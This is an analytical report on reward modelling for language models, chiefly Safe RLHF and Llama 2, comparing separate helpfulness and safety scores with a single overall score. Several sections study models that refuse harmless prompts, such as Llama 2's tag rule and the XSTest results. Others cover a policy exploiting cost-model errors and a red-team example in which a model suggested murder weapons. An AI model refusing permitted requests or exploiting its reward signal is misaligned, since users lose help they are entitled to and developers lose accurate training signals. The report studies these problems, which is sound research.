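| Multiplier | Harmful answer: 3 − 2λ | Refusal: −1 + 3λ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Harmful answer |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Tie |
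| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Refusal |

The refusal scores higher once the multiplier exceeds 0.8. If this were the only prompt, a policy could help with a crime 60 per cent of the time, refuse otherwise, and still satisfy the first-round limit, because its average cost would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. Under the later limit of −3, only a policy that always refused would pass. Real training averages over thousands of prompts, but very safe answers can still offset harmful ones, which is a good reason to set the limit well below zero.

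### How the multiplier moves

In the published paper, the policy's training loss divides the combined score by 1 + λ. Leaving aside details of the reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy is trained towards answers that score well on:

$$\frac{R(y) - \lambda C(y)}{1 + \lambda}$$

The division makes the score a weighted average of reward and negative cost, without changing which answer scores higher. At a multiplier of 0.8, reward has 56 per cent of the weight and cost has 44. A large multiplier therefore shifts the balance without also making the training steps larger.

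The published version applies the full penalty for moving away from the starting model to both the reward and the cost. After the division, the penalty's strength stays the same whatever the multiplier. In their first version, Dai and colleagues applied half the penalty to each. Both versions list the same coefficient, 0.1, so someone reimplementing the method from the first version would get a penalty half as strong.

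That penalty determines how abruptly behaviour changes near the tipping point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proves that, for a fixed multiplier, the best policy is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards answers with a high net reward. In the example, with Safe RLHF's penalty and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the best policy would favour the harmful answer by about 19 to 1 at a multiplier of 0.7, and the refusal by about 148 to 1 at 1.0. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but a small change in the multiplier can make a large difference.

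After each policy update, Safe RLHF changes the multiplier as follows:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$$

Here k is the update number, α is a learning rate, and $J_C$ is estimated from a moving average of recent costs. Suppose the limit is −3, the average cost is −1, λ is 1 and α is 0.04, as in the later rounds. Then $J_C$ is 2, and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to about 0.92.

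*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes standard methods as changing the multiplier directly in proportion to the violation and resetting it to zero if it goes negative. Updating the logarithm instead keeps the multiplier positive without a reset, but it also makes small multipliers change slowly. A violation that adds 0.08 to a multiplier of 1 would add only 0.02 to a multiplier of 0.5. If λ has fallen far while answers were safe, it will be slow to recover when harmful answers return.

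The moving multiplier, which Dai and colleagues present as a replacement for hand-tuned weights, removes one such weight, but the developer must still choose the limit, the multiplier's starting value and its learning rate. All three changed between rounds. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that these methods are sensitive to the starting value and learning rate. Setting them too high can reduce reward, and setting them too low can lead to constraint violations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit.

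The multiplier is also the same for every prompt, and extra safety raises an answer's score even when the answer is already safe. For the user who wants to steal the show at a talent contest, suppose useful tips have a reward of 1 and a cost of −3, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −6. At a multiplier of 0.8, the tips score 3.4 and the refusal scores 3.8. The policy would learn a false refusal even though both answers have costs well below zero. A cost model might produce these numbers if it had learned to associate "steal" with danger, though it shouldn't if it followed the annotation guide.

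### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta also began with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its annotators had rated how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, $y_c$, to the rejected one, $y_r$, and Meta used the rating as a margin, m:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r) - m\big)$$

Meta tried two scales for the margin, each decreasing from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" preferences. The smaller scale used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the larger used 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. The higher loss makes training keep widening the gap between the two scores.

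Margins raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5 per cent to 63.0 with the smaller margins and 62.9 with the larger ones. On "significantly better" pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1 per cent to 80.4 and 80.7 respectively. The larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. Margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Meta noted could matter because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how scores are distributed. Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the improvements diminished with more data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that training on the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

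Meta's second change, which applied only to the safety model, mattered more. It added an auxiliary loss that trains the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, as the classification terms do in Safe RLHF's cost loss. Llama 2's scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 corresponds to zero before the final logistic function. The auxiliary loss raised recall, the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5, from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent, and accuracy on safety rankings from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent. Meta and Peking University thus both found that they needed absolute labels in addition to rankings.

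Meta included some safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data and drew about 10 per cent of the safety model's data from helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that this 10 per cent especially helped the safety model rank two safe answers. It may also have made the model somewhat more likely to score a useful safe answer above an empty one.

### Llama 2's switching rule

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw out unsafe answers. It then combined the safety score, $R_s$, and the helpfulness score, $R_h$, as follows:

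$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then reversed the logistic function, which stretches the scores back out from the range between 0 and 1. It next whitened the scores, shifting and scaling them to a standard average and spread, and finally subtracted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Meta's paper includes an answer to a user who asks how Ponzi schemes operate and how "the masterminds" set them up. The answer describes recruiting investors, faking documents and paying early investors with later investors' money, and ends by saying that such schemes are illegal. It scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Since 0.21 is above the threshold, everything depends on the tag:

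| | Prompt tagged | Prompt not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score used | Safety, 0.21 | Helpfulness, 0.98 |
| Score after reversing the logistic function | −1.3 | 3.9 |

Whitening makes the final score relative to those of other answers, but −1.3 would normally be poor and 3.9 excellent. Training would therefore discourage the answer if someone had tagged the prompt and encourage it otherwise. Most of the answer could appear in an encyclopaedia, so it isn't obvious which outcome is right, but the rule can't produce a score in between.

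On tagged prompts, Llama 2's reward uses only the safety score. Suppose Meta had tagged the talent-contest question, and useful tips scored 0.94 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, while a refusal scored 0.96 and 0.10. Almost any weighted average would rank the tips higher, but Llama 2's rule would rank the refusal higher because its safety score is 0.02 higher. The safety model might still discourage needless refusals, thanks to its helpfulness data and guidelines that favour informative answers, but if it gets a borderline prompt wrong, the helpfulness model can't correct the error.

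On untagged prompts, the safety score has no effect unless it is below 0.15. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.98 would receive 3.9 at a safety score of 0.16 and −1.8 at 0.14. Meta reports that this threshold catches 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in its safety test set (recall) and that 89 per cent of the answers it catches are unsafe (precision). The 90.4 per cent recall above is for a threshold of 0.5, which flags many more answers. The remaining 45 per cent of unsafe answers would be scored on helpfulness alone if their prompts were untagged. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe answers are rarer and false alarms make up more of the answers caught.

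Meta used the formula in only part of Llama 2's training. Until the fourth version of the chat model, Meta relied on rejection sampling, which meant generating several answers to each prompt, picking the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model on the selected answers. Meta added reinforcement learning with the combined score after that, so the formula alone can't explain how the finished model behaves.

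The approach is attractive in practice because nobody has to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues similarly trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for a Chinese reasoning model, assigned each general query to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset, and used only the matching reward. As with Llama 2's tags, putting a harmless query in the safety dataset removes the direct reward for answering it helpfully.

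### What one overall score can represent

A single reward model can, in principle, handle both criteria. Once the multiplier λ is fixed, R − λC is itself a single score, and a large enough model trained on overall preferences could learn it. That model could also learn a compromise that varies from prompt to prompt, whereas Safe RLHF applies the same multiplier to every prompt.

A single score doesn't preserve the information needed to change the compromise between reward and cost. Suppose annotators judge answers by subtracting cost from reward, giving cost a weight of 1. An answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2 has an overall score of 1, and so does an answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. If the developer later doubles the weight on cost, the first answer should fall to −1 and the second should stay at 1. The overall scores don't show which answer should fall, so a developer who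 has only those must collect new labels. With separate scores, the developer can change the weight and train the policy again.

An overall score may also reflect a compromise that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) deals with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the training data, such as how much weight each annotator gives to caution. It proves that standard preference learning combines such judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

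Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers to the lock-picking question: a full explanation, a guarded answer and a refusal. Sixty rank them in that order. The other 40 put the guarded answer first, the refusal second and the full explanation last. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the full explanation wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and the guarded answer wins 70 per cent, because everyone prefers it to the refusal. The reward model would therefore score the guarded answer highest, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer the full explanation to it. Without the refusal in the data, the full explanation would score highest.

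Separate questions would help here if the annotators differed only over how to weigh helpfulness against safety. They would help less if the annotators disagreed about whether lock-picking advice is harmful, because that disagreement would also appear in the safety labels. A developer can also keep the overall question and train a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, as *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes. A wide range is a sign that annotators may have applied different standards.

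### Rewarding competent help with crime

One objection to a helpfulness score that ignores law and morality is that half of the training signal then pushes the policy towards serious harm. If annotators answered a single question about overall quality instead, they would rate a plan for a crime lower from the start.

Dai and colleagues address this with the constraint. In the earlier example, the harmful answer's reward of 3 was no longer enough once the multiplier passed 0.8, and the multiplier rises if a policy produces enough such answers to break the limit. The instruction to leave morality out of the helpfulness score also has a benefit, because it keeps one scorer that consistently rewards answering. If annotators marked answers down for seeming improper, the reward model would learn some of their caution, and the policy might then lose reward for answering borderline prompts.

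But the reply depends on the cost model being accurate. Suppose the cost model mistakenly gives the harmful answer a cost of −1 instead of 2. Its combined score becomes 3 + λ, and the refusal scores higher only when the multiplier exceeds 2. The mistake also lowers the measured average cost, which pushes the multiplier down when it should go up. In the second and third rounds, the cost models classified about 85 per cent of test answers correctly, which leaves many errors for a policy to exploit. An overall reward model makes mistakes too, but it has no separate component that rewards a crime plan for being thorough.

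One of Dai and colleagues' red-team examples looks like a product of these opposing pressures. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer, then suggested a small concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun, then declined again. The third-round model simply refused. Dai and colleagues regard mixed answers like the first-round model's as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and safer.

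The same objection applies to Llama 2, whose helpfulness model gave the Ponzi-scheme answer a score of 0.98. That score has no effect if the prompt is tagged, but otherwise the only protection is the 0.15 threshold. Meta's method has no multiplier that rises when harmful answers get through.

Separate scorers also make misuse easier. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their published data to train a model with "reversed objectives". A malicious developer with a reward model that already excludes morality would only need to set the multiplier to zero, without reversing any objective.

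## Whether separate questions give better labels and scoring models

A developer can check labels and scoring models before training a chat model on them. If annotators often disagree, the labels are noisy. If a scoring model often picks a different answer from the annotator on comparisons it hasn't seen, the chat model will learn the scoring model's errors. These checks don't show how the finished chat model will behave, but they make it easier to see what the questions contributed because they don't involve the rule for combining helpfulness and safety scores.

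### Agreement in Safe RLHF

In the most direct comparison, Dai and colleagues had annotators label answers from the first round of Safe RLHF with a single overall preference, keeping the rest of the process the same. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65 per cent of overall preferences, compared with 69.00 per cent of helpfulness rankings and 66.53 per cent of safety rankings.

The gaps are larger than they look, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the overall question scores 0.23, safety 0.33 and helpfulness 0.38. (This assumes that ties are rare and that annotators don't favour whichever answer they see first.)

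The rule that safe answers must rank above unsafe ones probably raised the safety figure. When a pair contains one of each, annotators who see the same labels and follow the rule will always agree, whatever they think of the answers. If a third of the pairs were like this and annotators guessed on the rest, they would agree about 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they actually did. The helpfulness ranking has no such rule, so its 69 per cent agreement is better evidence that separating the questions helped.

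The helpfulness question is also easier, because annotators can ignore law, morality and correctness. They would presumably agree even more often on which answer was longer, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the labels are better. Dai and colleagues' two questions together cover most of what the overall question covers, but they leave the developer to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

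Dai and colleagues also measured how often the researchers approved of the annotators' labels in quality checks. The approval rate was at least 90 per cent with separate questions and averaged below 80 per cent with the overall question. However, the researchers accepted a batch of separate labels only if its approval rate reached 90 per cent, so the higher figure partly reflects which batches they kept.

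Preparation also affects this comparison. Dai and colleagues wrote guides because annotators could find the separated dimensions hard to grasp, but they describe none for the overall question. In the failed first weeks of BeaverTails, annotators using separate rankings matched the researchers only 60 to 70 per cent of the time, which is probably worse than the overall question did later. The high approval rate therefore reflects separate questions combined with long guides, a screening test and weeks of correction. A fairer comparison would give the overall question the same support, including worked examples of when a helpful answer is too risky.

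### The same questions in a larger dataset

The larger BeaverTails release used the same two rankings, but Ji and colleagues report agreement of only 62.39 per cent on helpfulness and 60.91 per cent on safety. Both figures are close to the 61.65 per cent that Dai and colleagues found for the overall question.

Separate questions may still help, because nobody asked the overall question about the same answers in the larger release, and agreement on it might have been even lower. But agreement on helpfulness fell by 6.6 percentage points between the two samples even though the question stayed the same, while switching to the overall question in Safe RLHF lowered agreement by 7.4 points. Since the choice of sample can matter almost as much as the choice of question, one comparison on one sample is weak evidence. Dai and colleagues also give no margin of error for it.

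Several differences between the samples could explain the fall. The larger release has almost six distinct answers per prompt, compared with about four in the smaller one, and a longer list is likely to contain more near-ties. The source of the answers also matters. Ji and colleagues had four chat models answer 140 red-team prompts, then had the answers judged by their annotators, by GPT-4 and by a moderation model. The three judges disagreed about safety more often on answers from the two less safe models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B.

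In the larger release, annotators agreed on 81.68 per cent of the safe-or-unsafe labels, or about 0.63 on the chance-adjusted scale, which is far higher than their agreement on either ranking. The cost model's zero point is therefore based on more consistent judgements than its ordering of answers. The gap doesn't prove that absolute labels are a better kind of question, because ranking two similar answers is harder than judging whether one of them is dangerous.

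Even so, annotators disagreed about almost one label in five. If their disagreements on the two answers in a pair were independent, they would differ on at least one label in about a third of pairs. Annotators who started from different labels could then rank the two answers in opposite orders by following the ordering rule. This might partly explain the low agreement on safety rankings, unless the annotators ranking each pair all worked from the same set of labels.

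### How well the scoring models learned the labels

Dai and colleagues tested a new reward model and cost model in each round. They also tested a "unified" pair trained on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds. The table gives the percentage of test judgements each model predicted correctly.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, helpfulness rankings | 78.13 | 75.73 | 77.32 | 73.95 |
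| Cost model, safety rankings | 74.47 | 76.07 | 74.17 | 70.44 |
| Cost model, safety labels | 95.62 | 84.54 | 85.88 | 85.83 |

Whether 78 per cent is good depends on how noisy the labels are. The 69 per cent agreement on helpfulness rankings could arise if 81 in 100 annotators favoured the same answer on every pair, and a perfect model would then be right 81 per cent of the time. It could also arise if annotators were unanimous on 38 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and a perfect model would then be right only 69 per cent of the time. The maximum possible accuracy is between these two figures, so the first reward model was probably close to it. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, similarly put the maximum for older preference datasets at 60 to 70 per cent because annotators disagree.

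For the overall question, the same reasoning puts the maximum accuracy somewhere between 62 and 74 per cent. If the agreement figures hold for the test data, even a perfect model of the overall preferences would be less accurate on its own test than Safe RLHF's reward model was on helpfulness. This is the strongest argument for separate questions that these numbers support.

The claim that separate questions give better scoring models remains an inference, because Dai and colleagues' table has no entry for the reward model they trained on overall preferences. Even with that entry, the comparison would be awkward because each model would be predicting answers to a different question. A better test would have both systems predict a third set of judgements, such as careful decisions by people who had seen neither set of annotation guidelines. The separate models would also need a weight for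 combining their scores.

The cost model matched 95.62 per cent of the first-round safety labels, which is surprisingly high. If annotators had agreed only 81.68 per cent of the time, as in the larger BeaverTails release, the model's accuracy could not have exceeded about 90 per cent, so the first-round labels were presumably more consistent. Accuracy fell by 11 points in the second round, when the researchers added prompts that had successfully attacked the previous model. By then the policy also gave fewer plainly harmful answers, so the remaining cases were probably harder to judge.

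Ji and colleagues offer another sign that annotators kept the two questions separate. They plotted the reward model's scores for safe and unsafe answers and found no significant correlation between helpfulness and the safety label. If annotators had marked harmful answers down for helpfulness, safe answers would probably have scored higher. But most of the prompts were red-team questions, for which the unsafe answer is often the one that does what the user asked. Annotators could have marked such answers up for complying and down for being harmful, and the two effects could cancel out in the averages. Reward scores are also comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so a better check would look at pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

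### Llama 2's cross-test

Meta tested each of Llama 2's two reward models on both helpfulness and safety comparisons. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. The table splits the results by how strongly annotators preferred their choice.

| Comparisons and model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
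|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pairs, safety model | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety pairs, helpfulness model | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness pairs, safety model | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness pairs, helpfulness model | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

Meta's helpfulness and safety models each did best on their own kind of comparison. Meta suggested that a single model might perform worse because the two aims can conflict, and it would have to detect adversarial prompts as well as pick the better answer. Training two models, in Meta's view, makes the task easier.

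However, the helpfulness model led by 7 points on helpfulness pairs, while the safety model led by only 1.7 points on safety pairs. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness data plus other comparisons drawn equally from the safety collection and public datasets, so its training data included plenty of safety comparisons. Only about 10 per cent of the safety model's training data was helpfulness comparisons.

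Models trained without safety data can do worse than guessing on safety comparisons. SteamSHP-XL, a public model that predicts which answer people will find more helpful, scored 43.8 per cent on Meta's safety pairs and 34.2 per cent on Anthropic's red-team comparisons. Meta's helpfulness model scored 62.8 and 71.0 per cent on the same tests. SteamSHP-XL's low scores match the reversal that Anthropic saw in 2022.

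Meta's helpfulness model is therefore closer to a single model of both qualities than its name implies. It averaged 63.0 per cent across the two test sets. Using it for helpfulness pairs and the safety model for safety pairs would raise the average to 63.9 per cent. This small gain comes entirely from the safety model's lead on safety pairs, and almost half of that lead is due to its auxiliary loss.

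One good argument for a separate safety model is its accuracy on clear cases, which the averages hide. When annotators thought one answer was significantly safer, the safety model ranked the pair wrongly 5.7 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1 per cent. These cases matter most, because a policy that receives high scores for plainly dangerous answers can learn much worse behaviour than one that receives the wrong score on a near-tie. Meta also stressed accuracy on clearly different answers.

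The comparison has no baseline model trained on both specialists' combined data with the same auxiliary loss, so it can't show how much Meta gained by training two models. It also shows little about the effect of asking separate questions, because Meta had no overall preferences to compare with the separate ones. The closest substitute was GPT-4, which Meta asked to choose the "best answer" without training it on Meta's labels. GPT-4 matched annotators on 58.6 per cent of helpfulness pairs and 58.1 per cent of safety pairs. It did worse than each specialist on that specialist's own task, but better than the safety model at judging helpfulness.

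### Single scores on borderline prompts

Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench, tests reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was decided in advance. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The safety section has 740 pairs. In some, the right answer is a refusal and the wrong one is harmful. In another 250, the prompt is harmless but contains a word that sounds dangerous, and the right answer is to help.

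By 2024 Lambert and colleagues had evaluated more than 80 models. Four of them illustrate the range, with the percentage of pairs each got right:

| Reward model | Refuse dangerous requests | Refuse unsafe prompts with trigger words | Answer safe prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
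| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |

Starling-RM-34B gives each answer one score and still does well in all three columns. A single score can therefore rank a refusal higher when the prompt asks for a bomb recipe and an explanation higher when it asks how to kill a computer process. Qwen's chat model, whose own probabilities serve as its scores, tends to favour refusal even when the prompt is safe. UltraRM tends to favour answering even when the prompt is unsafe, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

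UltraRM's 18 per cent would be alarming in a system with one scorer, but a separate helpfulness scorer like Safe RLHF's should produce roughly that result. Testing that scorer alone would therefore be misleading. A sensible test would combine its score with the cost model's, using a weight from actual training, and the result would depend on that weight.

The contents of the training data can also shift these scores considerably. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of Zephyr, a small open chat model, that differed only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The version trained on data with refusals removed scored 61.0 per cent on the safety section, while the other scored 74.3 per cent.

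RewardBench's software can also test models on Safe RLHF's preference data, but Lambert and colleagues left those results out of the benchmark score. They say they excluded extra datasets because the results were noisy or the instructions for using the data were unclear. Annotators agreed on only 60 to 70 per cent of the rankings, so it makes sense that someone who wanted pairs with a definite right answer would choose other data.

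### What Anthropic's safety labels rewarded

Separate questions can still yield poor labels. Chehbouni and colleagues read roughly 4,200 answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. They judged only 11.8 per cent acceptable, meaning the assistant had declined for safety reasons or explained the problem and offered advice. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the assistant had misunderstood the question, repeated it or produced nonsense. In one case, a user asked for a list of perverse words and the assistant printed a placeholder where a word should have been.

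The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". BeaverTails and Llama 2 partly avoid this problem because their safe-or-unsafe labels identify pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

The audit's labels are also noisy. One person read each conversation, and when the team read 400 of them a second time, the two readings agreed only moderately, at 0.50 on a chance-adjusted scale. The overall proportions barely changed, so the audit's general findings are probably right even if many individual labels are debatable.

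Chehbouni and colleagues then trained a classifier on their own labels and ran it on BeaverTails. It classed 19 per cent of the harmless conversations as unhelpful. In Anthropic's data, 79 per cent of the preferred answers that weren't harmful were unhelpful. The difference is large and favours BeaverTails, but the comparison is rough. The classifier had been trained on Anthropic's conversations, and the audit puts the harmless share of BeaverTails at 55 per cent, while Ji and colleagues report about 45. Different models also wrote the answers in the two datasets, so the annotators' instructions may explain little of the difference.

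To see what a model would learn from Anthropic's labels, the team trained three older language models that had little or no previous safety training. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then tested the results on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that really are unsafe. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused almost nothing. Adding the safety comparisons increased refusals of both kinds, as the percentages in the middle two columns show:

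| Base model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused, filtered data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7 | 61.2 | 23.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0 | 44.2 | 17.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0 | 62.5 | 21.4 | 59.3 |

For the filtered data, the team removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", after noticing that some of these terms appeared mostly in the red-team conversations and others mostly in the helpful ones. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people. This looks like the sorting shortcut that Anthropic had suspected in its own reward model.

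Filtering reduced false refusals for two of the three models. It also made all three less likely to refuse unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker tendency to refuse any prompt. The test overcounted deliberate refusals because it treated any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, including "I'm sorry, I don't understand". Such answers still don't help a user with a harmless question, though.

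Some of the red-team conversations weren't dangerous. In one, a crowdworker asked the assistant what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. When prompts like this are mixed with requests for help with violent crime, a model can learn little from the labels about treating them differently. A separate question about harm therefore needs enough innocent prompts, as well as a clear definition of harm.

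### Whether a score measures what its name says

Separate scores are attractive partly because a developer can see whether helpfulness or safety was responsible for an answer's low total. This only works if each score measures the quality it is named after.

ArmoRM, the strongest open model in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results, produces 19 named scores, including helpfulness, safety and honesty. A small additional network sets the weight of each score for a particular prompt, and the weighted scores sum to a single reward. ArmoRM can therefore give safety more weight for some prompts than for others, whereas Safe RLHF uses the same multiplier for every prompt.

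An informal audit in 2026 tested the 19 scores individually. On 800 comparisons from Anthropic's data, the helpfulness score agreed with the annotator's choice in only 42.9 per cent of cases, and the safety score in 52.0 per cent. Only the readability score passed the auditor's threshold of 65 per cent. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 scores passed, and the safety score reached 85.1 per cent.

The auditor concluded that Anthropic's comparisons mix too many qualities to test any one score. The helpfulness result may have a simpler explanation. The audit pooled Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team comparisons, and on a red-team prompt a good helpfulness score should often favour the answer that annotators rejected as more harmful. A result below 50 per cent could therefore mean that the score was working, if the sample contained enough red-team pairs. The safety score's poor result is harder to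 explain, because annotators made these comparisons partly on grounds of harm.

The audit's more useful test used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately on five qualities. The auditor selected pairs that differed clearly on one quality and little on the other four. The verbosity score was higher for the wordier answer 95 per cent of the time, whereas in Anthropic's data it had matched annotators' choices 39 per cent of the time. The score did measure wordiness, but Anthropic's annotators were choosing on other grounds.

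The two scores were less distinct on helpfulness. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the better answer 67 per cent of the time and the safety score 71 per cent. The gap is only eight pairs and could easily be chance, but a score that measured only safety should have been right close to half the time. The more helpful answers may also have been somewhat safer, though HelpSteer2 has no safety rating to check this against.

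Safe RLHF's scoring models could overlap in the same way. Both started from the same language model, and the safety guide rewards useful advice. BeaverTails labels every comparison on both criteria, so a researcher could check how often the cost model rates the more helpful answer as safer when both answers are safe.

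## Experiments that compare one question with two

Testing whether separate questions produce a better chat model requires training two policies from the same starting model, one on overall preferences and one on separate rankings, and comparing their answers. Meta never reported training Llama 2 on overall preferences, so the direct evidence comes from the Peking University group, which published three such comparisons. The policy trained on separate rankings did better in all three. But its training also used a second scoring model and an adaptive multiplier, while the other policy was trained with one scoring model and ordinary reinforcement learning.

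### The composite ranking in BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used the smaller release of BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 preference pairs. They trained one policy with Safe RLHF. For a second, they had their annotators rank answers by a composite of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained it on those rankings with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF builds on. They also used PPO to train a third policy on Anthropic's comparisons. For two more, they kept Safe RLHF's multiplier but replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. One used the highest of the 14 probabilities as the cost, and the other used their average.

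GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy, in per cent:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57 | 82.57 |
| Safe RLHF, highest of 14 classifiers | 74.00 | 64.50 |
| Safe RLHF, average of 14 classifiers | 69.43 | 59.07 |
| PPO on the composite ranking | 65.07 | 68.64 |
| PPO on Anthropic's data | 64.93 | 66.21 |

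Safe RLHF beat the composite policy by 20.5 points on helpfulness and 13.9 on safety. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the composite policy's single question, arguing that ranking several qualities at once makes the labels ambiguous and inconsistent. All ten percentages are multiples of 1/1,400, which suggests that GPT-4 judged 700 prompts and that a tie counted as half a win. The sampling error would then be less than four points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

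However, the composite policy also lacked a cost model, safe-or-unsafe labels and a multiplier, any of which could have caused the difference in results. Ji and colleagues also say that it used "reward shaping", their term for subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. A composite ranking yields only one score, so it isn't clear what they subtracted.

The two policies that use classifiers differ from full Safe RLHF mainly in the safety scorer. Replacing the cost model with the better set of classifiers lowered the safety win rate by 18 points, to below that of the composite policy. A separate safety signal and an adaptive multiplier are therefore not enough to make a policy safe. The cost model learned from both safety rankings and safety labels, so this result supports asking annotators which answer is safer as well as whether each one is safe.

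One weakness of that comparison is that a probability can't fall below zero, so the classifiers couldn't give clearly safe answers negative scores, as the cost model does. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test using a safety classifier's raw scores, which can be negative, and this also improved safety much less than the cost model did.

The policy trained on Anthropic's data did about as well as the composite policy, even though Anthropic's crowdworkers had answered separate questions. Separate questions alone may therefore achieve little if the developer pools the answers. But the two policies were also trained on different data. Anthropic's conversations run over several turns, and Ji and colleagues say that many of the utterances have little to do with helpfulness or safety. The policy trained on them often declined to answer or gave too little detail.

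Ji and colleagues don't describe the test prompts behind the table or make clear how GPT-4 judged the answers. The GPT-4 prompt they print covers one answer at a time, tells GPT-4 to "prioritize the harmlessness", and asks for a verdict of "flagged" or "unflagged". This prompt could produce a safety score, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 decided which of two answers was more helpful.

Ji and colleagues also don't report the sampling temperature they used for the win rates. This setting controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of 1.0, the Safe RLHF policy still gave dangerous advice in reply to some prompts, including one about self-harm, but they found it much safer at 0.001.

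### Overall preferences in Safe RLHF

For the second comparison, Dai and colleagues took answers from the first round of Safe RLHF, had annotators give a single overall preference for each pair, and trained a policy on those preferences with PPO. GPT-4 again compared this policy with Alpaca-7B. The policy became notably more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues show the win rates only in a plot, without exact numbers.

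The two accounts disagree about where the single question performs worse. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues list better agreement between annotators and better safety as the benefits of separating the questions. In BeaverTails, the composite policy improved slightly more on safety than on helpfulness, and it trailed Safe RLHF by more on helpfulness than on safety.

The BeaverTails and Safe RLHF experiments are probably not independent, so one should not count as a replication of the other. The BeaverTails scoring models have exactly the same test accuracy on helpfulness rankings and safety labels as those from the first round of Safe RLHF. Their accuracy on safety rankings differs by a single digit (74.37 and 74.47 per cent). The two papers therefore seem to describe the same scoring models, although the BeaverTails paper gives Alpaca-7B as the base model and the Safe RLHF paper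 gives LLaMA-7B.

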